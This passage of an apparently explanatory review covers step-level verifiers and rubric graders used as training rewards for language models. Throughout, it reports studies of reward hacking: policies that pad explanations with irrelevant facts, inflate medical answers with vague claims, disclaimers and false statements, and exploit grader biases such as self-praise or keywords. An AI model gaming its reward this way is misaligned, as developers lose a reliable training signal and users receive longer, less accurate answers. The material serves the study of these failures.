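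With the baseline in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's $\Delta$ on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on MATH-500 from −2.8 to 18.4. On IFEval, raising Claude Sonnet's reasoning effort from the default to high increased its accuracy as a judge from 84% to 92%, but its remaining errors favoured its own answers more, with its overestimation ratio rising from 0.98 to 1.63.

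## Verifiers that grade each step of a solution

Most of the checkers described so far give one verdict on a whole answer. In mathematics that verdict often depends on the final line, and a right final line can follow from bad reasoning. Suppose a bag holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and a model works out the chance of drawing one that isn't red:

1. The chance of drawing red is 16/64.
2. Cancelling the 6 above the line with the 6 below it gives 1/4.
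3. The chance of not drawing red is 1 − 1/4.
4. The answer is 3/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 works only by coincidence. The same method would wrongly turn 15/54 into 1/4. An exact checker that compares the final answer with a key passes this solution, so training on its verdict also rewards step 2. PhDs who re-graded solutions for Rao and colleagues found that such cases are common on hard problems.

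A process verifier scores every step, so it can mark down one step without marking down the others. Training it requires examples of good and bad steps, which the answer key doesn't provide.

### Human labels and labels from continuations

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected step labels from people. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. Labellers marked each step as positive (correct and makes progress), neutral (correct but makes no progress) or negative (wrong or unreasonable). For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

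To make the most of the labellers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, so the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient. It also meant that only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, so the labellers saw relatively few like the marble solution.

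Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a second model, the completer. It starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. If $k$ of $N$ continuations reach the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

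If three of eight attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their verifier on hard labels, which were simpler to use and worked about as well.

These labels measure whether the completer can reach the correct answer after a step, which isn't the same as whether the step is valid. In the marble solution, nearly every continuation from step 2 would reach 3/4, so the bad cancellation would get the best possible label. A correct step in a very hard problem could get a zero because the completer never reaches the answer.

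Hard labels also become more lenient as the number of continuations grows. If the completer recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, the mistaken step is labelled good 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps by hand: the automatic labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. That test used a 70-billion-parameter completer on school mathematics. The actual training labels may have been less accurate, because they came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight continuations and also covered the harder MATH problems.

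This method checks continuations against a known answer, so it can't label the steps of an open-ended proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a formal proof checker, to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

### Combining step scores by product or minimum

Choosing between solutions requires a single score for each one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score instead. The table applies both rules to invented scores for the marble solution and two other four-step solutions.

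| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble solution | 0.98, 0.30, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Slight doubt at every step | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| One doubtful step | 0.99, 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Both rules rank the marble solution last, but they disagree about which of the others is best. The product also falls as a solution gets longer. Ten steps scored at 0.90 each have a product of 0.35 but a minimum of 0.90. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so a solution with five doubtful steps can score the same as a solution with one.

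An example from a Hungarian school-leaving exam shows why step scores can help. An outcome verifier, trained only to predict whether the final answer is right, scored a wrong solution at 0.84 and a right one at 0.73. The process verifier of Wang and colleagues scored several steps of the wrong solution at 0.38 and all the steps they print from the right one at 0.85 or higher.

### Selecting solutions and finding the first error

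The early results came from best-of-n selection. Lightman and colleagues' verifier picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, given 1,860 candidates per problem. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, it succeeded on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote among the final answers. Wang and colleagues' process verifier, choosing among 256 candidates, beat their outcome verifier on MATH by 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on which model wrote the solutions. These models are several generations old, and the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

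Lightman and colleagues had trained the two large verifiers they compared on different solutions, so they also ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used their large process verifier instead of human labellers to mark one shared set of solutions. Small verifiers trained on its step labels did best, followed by those trained on its verdicts about whole solutions, then those trained on a check of the final answer. The whole-solution verdicts probably worked better than the final-answer check because the large verifier could reject a solution that had reached the right answer by luck.

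All these experiments count a problem as solved if the final answer is right, so they show that step scores help to find right answers but don't directly test whether the verifier can recognise bad reasoning. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests this. A model reads a problem and a solution, then names the first wrong step or declares that there is none. It has to find only the first error because it's debatable whether later steps count as wrong. In the marble solution, for example, steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from an earlier wrong step.

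The final score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. A verifier that approves everything gets 0% on the flawed solutions and 100% on the sound ones, so it scores zero. A verifier with accuracies of 40% and 90% scores 55%.

According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 3,400 cases, mostly of competition or Olympiad difficulty, and existing process verifiers generally failed to generalise to problems harder than those in the standard sets. General language models prompted to criticise each step often did better, as did a process verifier fine-tuned on PRM800K. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives the same summary of the results.

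Later results in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) suggest that the source of the labels still matters. The strongest verifier on this benchmark was the one with the most additional step-level supervision, and a verifier trained on machine-made pseudo-labels scored very low. Apparently, a verifier can be good at choosing solutions but bad at finding the mistake in one.

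### Training against step scores

Step scores seem most useful in training, because they could identify which part of a long solution the policy should change. Wang and colleagues found early on that rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model after every step raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome verifier supplied the reward.

After training, however, the same kind of verifier was less useful for selecting solutions. Before training, its picks on MATH problems were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the verifier reached 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verifier was no longer strong enough for the improved policy. The policy may also have learned to make mistakes that the verifier didn't detect, which could produce the same pattern.

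The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose staff had helped develop Math-Shepherd, gave up on process verifiers early in building its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects changed course, lists DeepSeek's reasons. Outside well-structured problems, it is often unclear what counts as a single small step, and even a clearly marked step can be hard to check. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and having to retrain the verifier then complicates the whole procedure. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format.

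DeepSeek's best-documented case of hacking involved a reward model for helpfulness rather than a step verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model of that name, says the policy could exploit the reward model's biases, hurting its performance on complex reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that a learned step verifier reintroduces the opportunity for gaming that exact answer checks had removed. Neither point establishes how much harm to expect from a step verifier in particular.

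In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained small Qwen models on mathematics with the product of the step scores as the reward, and tracked whether the final answers were right. The process reward rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. Wrong answers with high step scores tended to be longer than other wrong answers, with more steps and certain stock words. A second process verifier, from Wang and colleagues, gave the trained policy's solutions an average score of 0.03, while the verifier used in training gave them 0.51.

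The flat line calls for caution because it comes from problems selected for their difficulty. Correctness on these problems stayed close to zero for every method, including ordinary training on the answer check. The policy trained on step scores from these problems later reached 36.4% on MATH-500, while the policy trained on the answer check reached only 20.0%. So the process reward rose partly for bad reasons, but the policy trained on it still did better on other problems than the one trained on the answer check, which gave almost no signal.

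Training on the full set of MATH problems gave the opposite result. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy rewarded by step scores fell to 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for the same-sized policy rewarded by the answer check. This may be because the step scores displaced a reliable signal on the full set, whereas the hard problems provided hardly any signal to begin with. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 61.0% with step scores and 61.7% with the answer check, so the size of the harm also depends on the policy.

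### Step scores where the exact checker gives no signal

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses the exact checker whenever the checker's scores differ between answers to the same problem. Group-normalised training compares those answers with one another, so the policy learns nothing when all its attempts fail. A policy with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts about two thirds of the time ($0.95^8 = 0.66$). The smaller Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

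Only when all the attempts fail does VeriGate consult the process verifier. It gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_S$$

Here $r_j$ is the score of step $j$ and $S$ is the number of steps. With the scores from the table, steps 1 to 4 of the marble solution get 3.20, 2.22, 1.92 and 0.97. The method then subtracts the average over all steps of all attempts and divides by the standard deviation. Steps above the average become more likely and steps below it less likely.

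This normalisation cancels any trick that raises every attempt's score equally, but not one that only some attempts use, because those attempts still score higher than the others. The sum also appears to favour longer solutions, since each extra step with a positive score adds to the total.

*VeriGate* reports average accuracy gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These figures match the average of the relative gains on six benchmarks, where a rise from 6.67% to 10% on one small benchmark counts as 50%. Average accuracy itself rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, a modest improvement. Another variant of group-normalised training that used no step scores did better than VeriGate on MATH-500.

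The rule about when to use the step scores mattered more than the formula for combining them. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the simple product of the scores but applied it only where every attempt had failed, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 10.0% to 26.7%. The full VeriGate formula added only about one more percentage point.

### An exact reward for the reasons behind a decision

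The VeriGate experiments compare the process reward with final answers, because nobody had an exact measure of whether the reasoning was sound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. The policy model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, such as an intern's attempt to email a file. Each request has ten attributes, including the user's role, the destination and whether the file contains credentials. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work through all of them.

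The program finds every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are, and it is minimal if dropping any fact would leave the decision unsettled. Suppose a rule blocks any message that carries credentials to a public address, and no other rule applies to the request. The minimal sufficient reason for the block is that the message carries credentials and the address is public, so the sender's role is irrelevant.

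The exact reward combines two numbers. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited facts that belong to some minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites. Apart from small penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision, the reward is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed verifier, each with one defect. The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision, and another verifier measures recall without precision. Neither penalizes irrelevant facts. The other five defects were checking only the decision, misreading citations at random, confusing similar facts, missing one rule, and having a language model read the explanation.

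Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations (its selection error) and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average (its bias). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each verifier for 150 steps. They also tracked the exact reward, which started at 0.731, but did not use it in training. Where the table gives two final values, they come from separate runs.

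| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Bias | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| 15% random misreading | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Similar facts confused | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
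| Language model as reader | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier reported a score of 0.940 on test cases while the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with facts. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation cited eight facts, but only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so the exact reward was 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it the maximum score. The explanations also used slightly fewer words, so a length check would have missed the padding.

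The decision-only verifier failed differently. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The damaging verifier ranked worse explanations above better ones by rewarding a habit that the policy could easily adopt. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the padding to optimism, meaning that the verifier scored explanations too high. But the verifier that confused similar facts was also slightly optimistic, and it did little harm because it rarely preferred the worse explanation.

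In the first set of runs, randomly misreading 15% of the citations lowered true reward about as much as the sufficiency verifier did, so these runs don't show that optimism is worse than random error. The researchers calculate that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage, but only relative to their selection error and the share of training steps that changed the policy. A second implementation of the experiment gives clearer evidence that optimism is worse. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, and the recall-only verifier lowered it by 0.122, while the same random misreading lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012.

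The size of the damage didn't replicate. In the original runs, training on the sufficiency verifier did 0.218 worse than training on the exact reward. In ten further runs with different models and settings, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of them it was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers ruled out several technical explanations for the difference but did not explain it. One of the weaker models hardly exploited the verifier until it had more initial training on the task, which suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit the defect.

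### From access rules to learned step verifiers

This task is quite different from grading a mathematical derivation. The policy cites facts instead of building each step on earlier ones, and six of the seven flawed verifiers are programs with a single defect that the researchers wrote themselves. A learned verifier is likely to have many defects that nobody knows in advance.

The seventh did use a language model, Claude Haiku, and its single run ended level with the exact reward. But the language model only listed which facts an explanation cited, and the program still determined which of them mattered, which is similar to judging with a reference answer. The run therefore doesn't refute DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable when a learned model has to judge the reasoning itself.

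A reward that is computed exactly can still measure the wrong thing. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on five real access policies from public software. The model that had learned to pad its citations got the highest average score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything raised its recall to 0.965 and its precision was no worse than that of the model it started from. The differences in score between models were within the margin of error, but the formula clearly failed to penalise padding, which it had exposed in the original task.

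The lesson most likely to carry over is that a step verifier can reward material that is true but irrelevant. The labellers for PRM800K marked a step as neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and Lightman and colleagues got their best selection results by counting neutral steps as positive. A verifier scored this way gives nearly full marks to a correct but useless step. That does little harm when the verifier chooses among solutions by a model that never trained on its scores. But a model that did train on them could learn to pad its solutions with such steps, which would lower a product of step scores only slightly, usually leave the minimum unchanged, and raise the sums that VeriGate uses.

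## Rubric graders used as rewards in medicine and science

Medical and scientific questions often have no single final answer to match and no derivation to check step by step. Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on such questions. A person, or more often a language model, writes a list of criteria for each question. A rubric grader then judges the model's answer against each criterion, and its verdicts add up to a reward.

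A rubric-based reward can rise without the answers getting better. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### How criteria become a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the grader's verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

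$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes something undesirable, so an answer earns those points by not meeting it. All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' data are positive, so the reward is the share of available points that the answer earns.

Their criteria come from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics written by language models. One of its questions asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) print all 16 criteria for this question in *Rubric Dropout*. The table applies five of them, shortened and with invented weights, to two invented answers. The short answer gives only the ages. The long one adds anatomy and treatment, and wrongly claims that the injury usually needs surgery.

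| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | met | met |
| Gives the peak as ages 2 to 3 | 4 | met | met |
| Links the risk to loose ligaments and bone development | 3 | unmet | met |
| Has a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors | 2 | unmet | met |
| Leaves out unrelated treatment and diagnosis | 2 | met | unmet |
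| **Reward** | 16 | 11/16 = 0.69 | 14/16 = 0.88 |

The long answer loses two points for its false claim about surgery because the claim is off topic, and it would have lost the same two points for a true statement about treatment. Of the 16 criteria in the full rubric, 14 require the answer to include something, such as the exact phrase "ligament laxity" or a section titled "Upper Age Limit". The other two require the answer to be brief and focused. None requires everything else in the answer to be true.

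### A weak grader, a strong grader and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training normalised the rewards within each group of 16. A medical run went through the prompts five times, so the grader had to judge about a million answers against roughly 26 criteria each, a volume that leaves developers tempted to use cheap graders.

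A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Since the panel and the training grader scored the same answers against the same criteria, any gap between their scores comes from the grading. None of these models is from the policy's family, so the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found in rubric graders shouldn't affect the comparison.

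On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The paper reports "false-positive rates" of 10.3% and 19.8% for the weak grader, but these are shares of all criteria, since they sum to 100% with the agreements and false negatives. The panel gave the untrained model only about 25% of the available points in medicine and 30% in science, so the weak grader's false-positive rates as a share of unmet criteria were probably closer to 14% and 28%.

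### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can combine real improvement with credit for errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look at what the policy has just started to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they grade its answers to 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited ($N = 1$) if the training grader accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. It is wrongly credited if all three panel members also reject it ($J = 1$). The exploitation rate is the wrongly credited share of the newly credited weight:

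$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

If the newly credited criteria are worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 78 of those points, the rate is 39%. The measure is conservative because a criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
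| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader medical run, nearly two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member considered met. This share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

The rates probably overstate how much the policy had learned to exploit the grader. The policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria switch from rejected to accepted by chance, especially those the grader judges inconsistently. Once real progress slows, these chance switches make up more of the new credit, so the rate can rise even if the policy has found no new way to mislead the grader.

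On other measures, the policy trained with the weak grader also got worse late in training, but less sharply, and it still finished well above where it started. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 did the grading, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

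Yang and colleagues found a steeper fall with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. They also trained against GPT-4o-mini, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers to test questions with new rubrics. In science, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, much as in the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. At the end of training, GPT-4o-mini marked 88% of the medical criteria and 90% of the science criteria as met, and Claude marked nearly half of those as unmet. GPT-4o-mini rejected a criterion that Claude accepted in at most 3% of cases. The late science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

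Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The scores still declined after their peak, and GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37% of criteria in medicine and 30% in science. Most of these comparisons used a single run per setting.

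### Three recurring grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the training grader had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into types. There were three broad types, which can be illustrated with criteria from the nursemaid's elbow rubric.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. One criterion requires the answer to explain that older children rarely get the injury because a bone in the elbow widens and a ligament strengthens. A grader making this error would accept an answer that mentions only the ligament.

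In 34.6% of cases, the grader treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. Another criterion requires a statement that the injury is very rare after age seven. If the answer states only that the injury mainly affects toddlers, the grader might infer the rest and mark the criterion as met.

In the remaining 29.4%, it checked the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim. For example, an answer that puts the peak age at four to five might get credit for a criterion that requires two to three.

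These errors are especially easy for a policy to exploit because vague sentences are easier to write than specific ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) explains how this affects group-normalised training. Suppose one answer tells a patient to seek emergency care and another only recommends "appropriate medical attention". If the grader credits both, the specific answer loses its advantage, and the vague one can outscore it by earning a point on another criterion. Over many prompts, this trains the policy to give generic answers.

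The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect general limits of rubric grading, not blind spots in one model. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 wrote all the explanations and was told to describe only the logical structure and leave out the subject matter. This could have made different errors look more alike than they were.

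### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better grader reduces these errors, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To see whether the strong-grader medical run had improved the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare its final answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On 70% of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, their preference changed from the trained model to the original when the rubric was withheld.

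The judges working without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges rated completeness higher but factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality lower. The strong grader still did less harm than the weak one. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

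However, the instructions for judging without a rubric told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it tells the judges how to settle the trade-off the experiment was meant to examine. A different prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the original model.

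### Presence criteria, length and false claims

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight was for specific assertions, and the rest of the presence criteria covered lists, topics, safety disclaimers and style. Only 8.6% of the weight was for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable.

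This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met, counted by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges' safety ratings didn't improve. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

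When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but there was almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). Factual correctness may therefore have fallen mostly because the answers made more claims. The judges score answers by the number of errors, giving 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four, so an answer with two false claims in twenty scores higher than one with five in fifty. A patient may also prefer the first answer, even though 10% of the claims are false in both.

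The pattern was weaker on HealthBench prompts. With the physicians' rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, excluding ties. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 57%, and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this fits HealthBench's better balance, since it gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and avoiding faults. That balance could explain why judges using the rubrics favoured the trained model less often, but not why judges without them found less deterioration, because the model was never trained on HealthBench's rubrics.

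These correlations don't show that the rubric's structure caused the damage. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Eat Your Precision*, because they changed the reward. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same collection of medical rubrics, but combined the usual reward, recall ($R$), with precision ($P$), which is roughly the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary to meet the rubric. They used the same formula as Arunkumar and colleagues did for access decisions, $2PR/(P + R)$, with an added setting that can give more weight to either part. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, all three sentences of the short nursemaid's elbow answer count towards precision, and only 8 of the long answer's 20 sentences do. The short answer then scores 0.81 and the long one 0.55, whereas the long one scored higher on recall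 alone.

With the usual reward, the trained model beat the original in only 10.6% of comparisons on held-out medical prompts. With the precision term, it won 68.0%. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The answers of the model trained with the precision term covered about as much of the rubric and were less than half as long. This strongly suggests that the missing precision penalty caused much of the damage.

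The size of the improvement is less certain because the judge's instructions, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues, mention conciseness and factual correctness, and the precision term also rewards both. Ryu and colleagues report that judges with other prompts still preferred their model to the original. But their reward penalises unnecessary and false sentences together, so we can't tell from the main comparison which penalty mattered more.

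Developers can also try to repair the rubric before training. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. In their method, one model writes answers that satisfy the rubric despite a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch them. With the revised rubrics, a grader picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% with rubrics written in a single attempt. However, the revisions can cover only the defects that the first model produces, and the model being trained may find others.

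### The self-internalization gap

Running a panel of three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

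$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

The logarithms are averaged over tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. A gap close to zero means that the policy tends to write the same thing whether or not it sees the rubric.

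In the weak-grader runs, the gap moved towards zero, then levelled off or reversed midway through training. The training reward showed no such change and peaked at or near the last checkpoint. In all four main runs, the gap's best point fell within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but two measures that both improve early in training will correlate even if they have little else in common.

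The signal works only if the answers that the policy writes when given the rubric remain good. They remained good throughout the weak-grader medical run, with panel scores between 0.75 and 0.83. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the 0.38 that the trained policy reached without it.

Stopping training at the right time made little difference to the panel's score. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best checkpoint, and the checkpoint chosen using the gap scored at most 0.13% below it.

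The gap also can't show whether a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Checking the panel against human experts

The exploitation rate is valid only if the panel is right when it overrules the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from experts in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails, with 100 as a perfect score.

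| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with experts more than the weak grader did, but barely more than the strong grader did. So when the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the strong grader's new credit, experts might have agreed with either the panel or the grader. The evidence of exploitation is firmer for the weak grader, which agreed less with experts and had a rising rejection rate.

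The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these graders. Nobody checked whether the panel agrees with experts equally well on answers from a policy that has learned to satisfy a grader, where the panel's errors could matter most. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

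### Injecting known biases into a rubric judge

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which grading error led to which change in the policy. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a testbed called CHERRL that isolates one bias at a time. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another checks only for a chosen feature:

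$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so an answer that has the feature and a rubric score of 0.6 gets 1.1, more than a perfect answer without the feature. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts gaining reward from the bonus instead of from better answers.

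Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The four features were certain words, a friendly closing tone, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, all except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. They suspect that the features were too rare in those two settings for the policy to discover them in time.

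A control run without any bonus shows how much the exploitation reduced performance. The table gives HealthBench scores after training on HealthBench, and scores on IFBench, a separate instruction-following test, after training on VerInstruct.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
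| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| Bonus for friendly tone | 43.2 | no exploitation |
| Bonus for fixed format | no exploitation | 27.3 |

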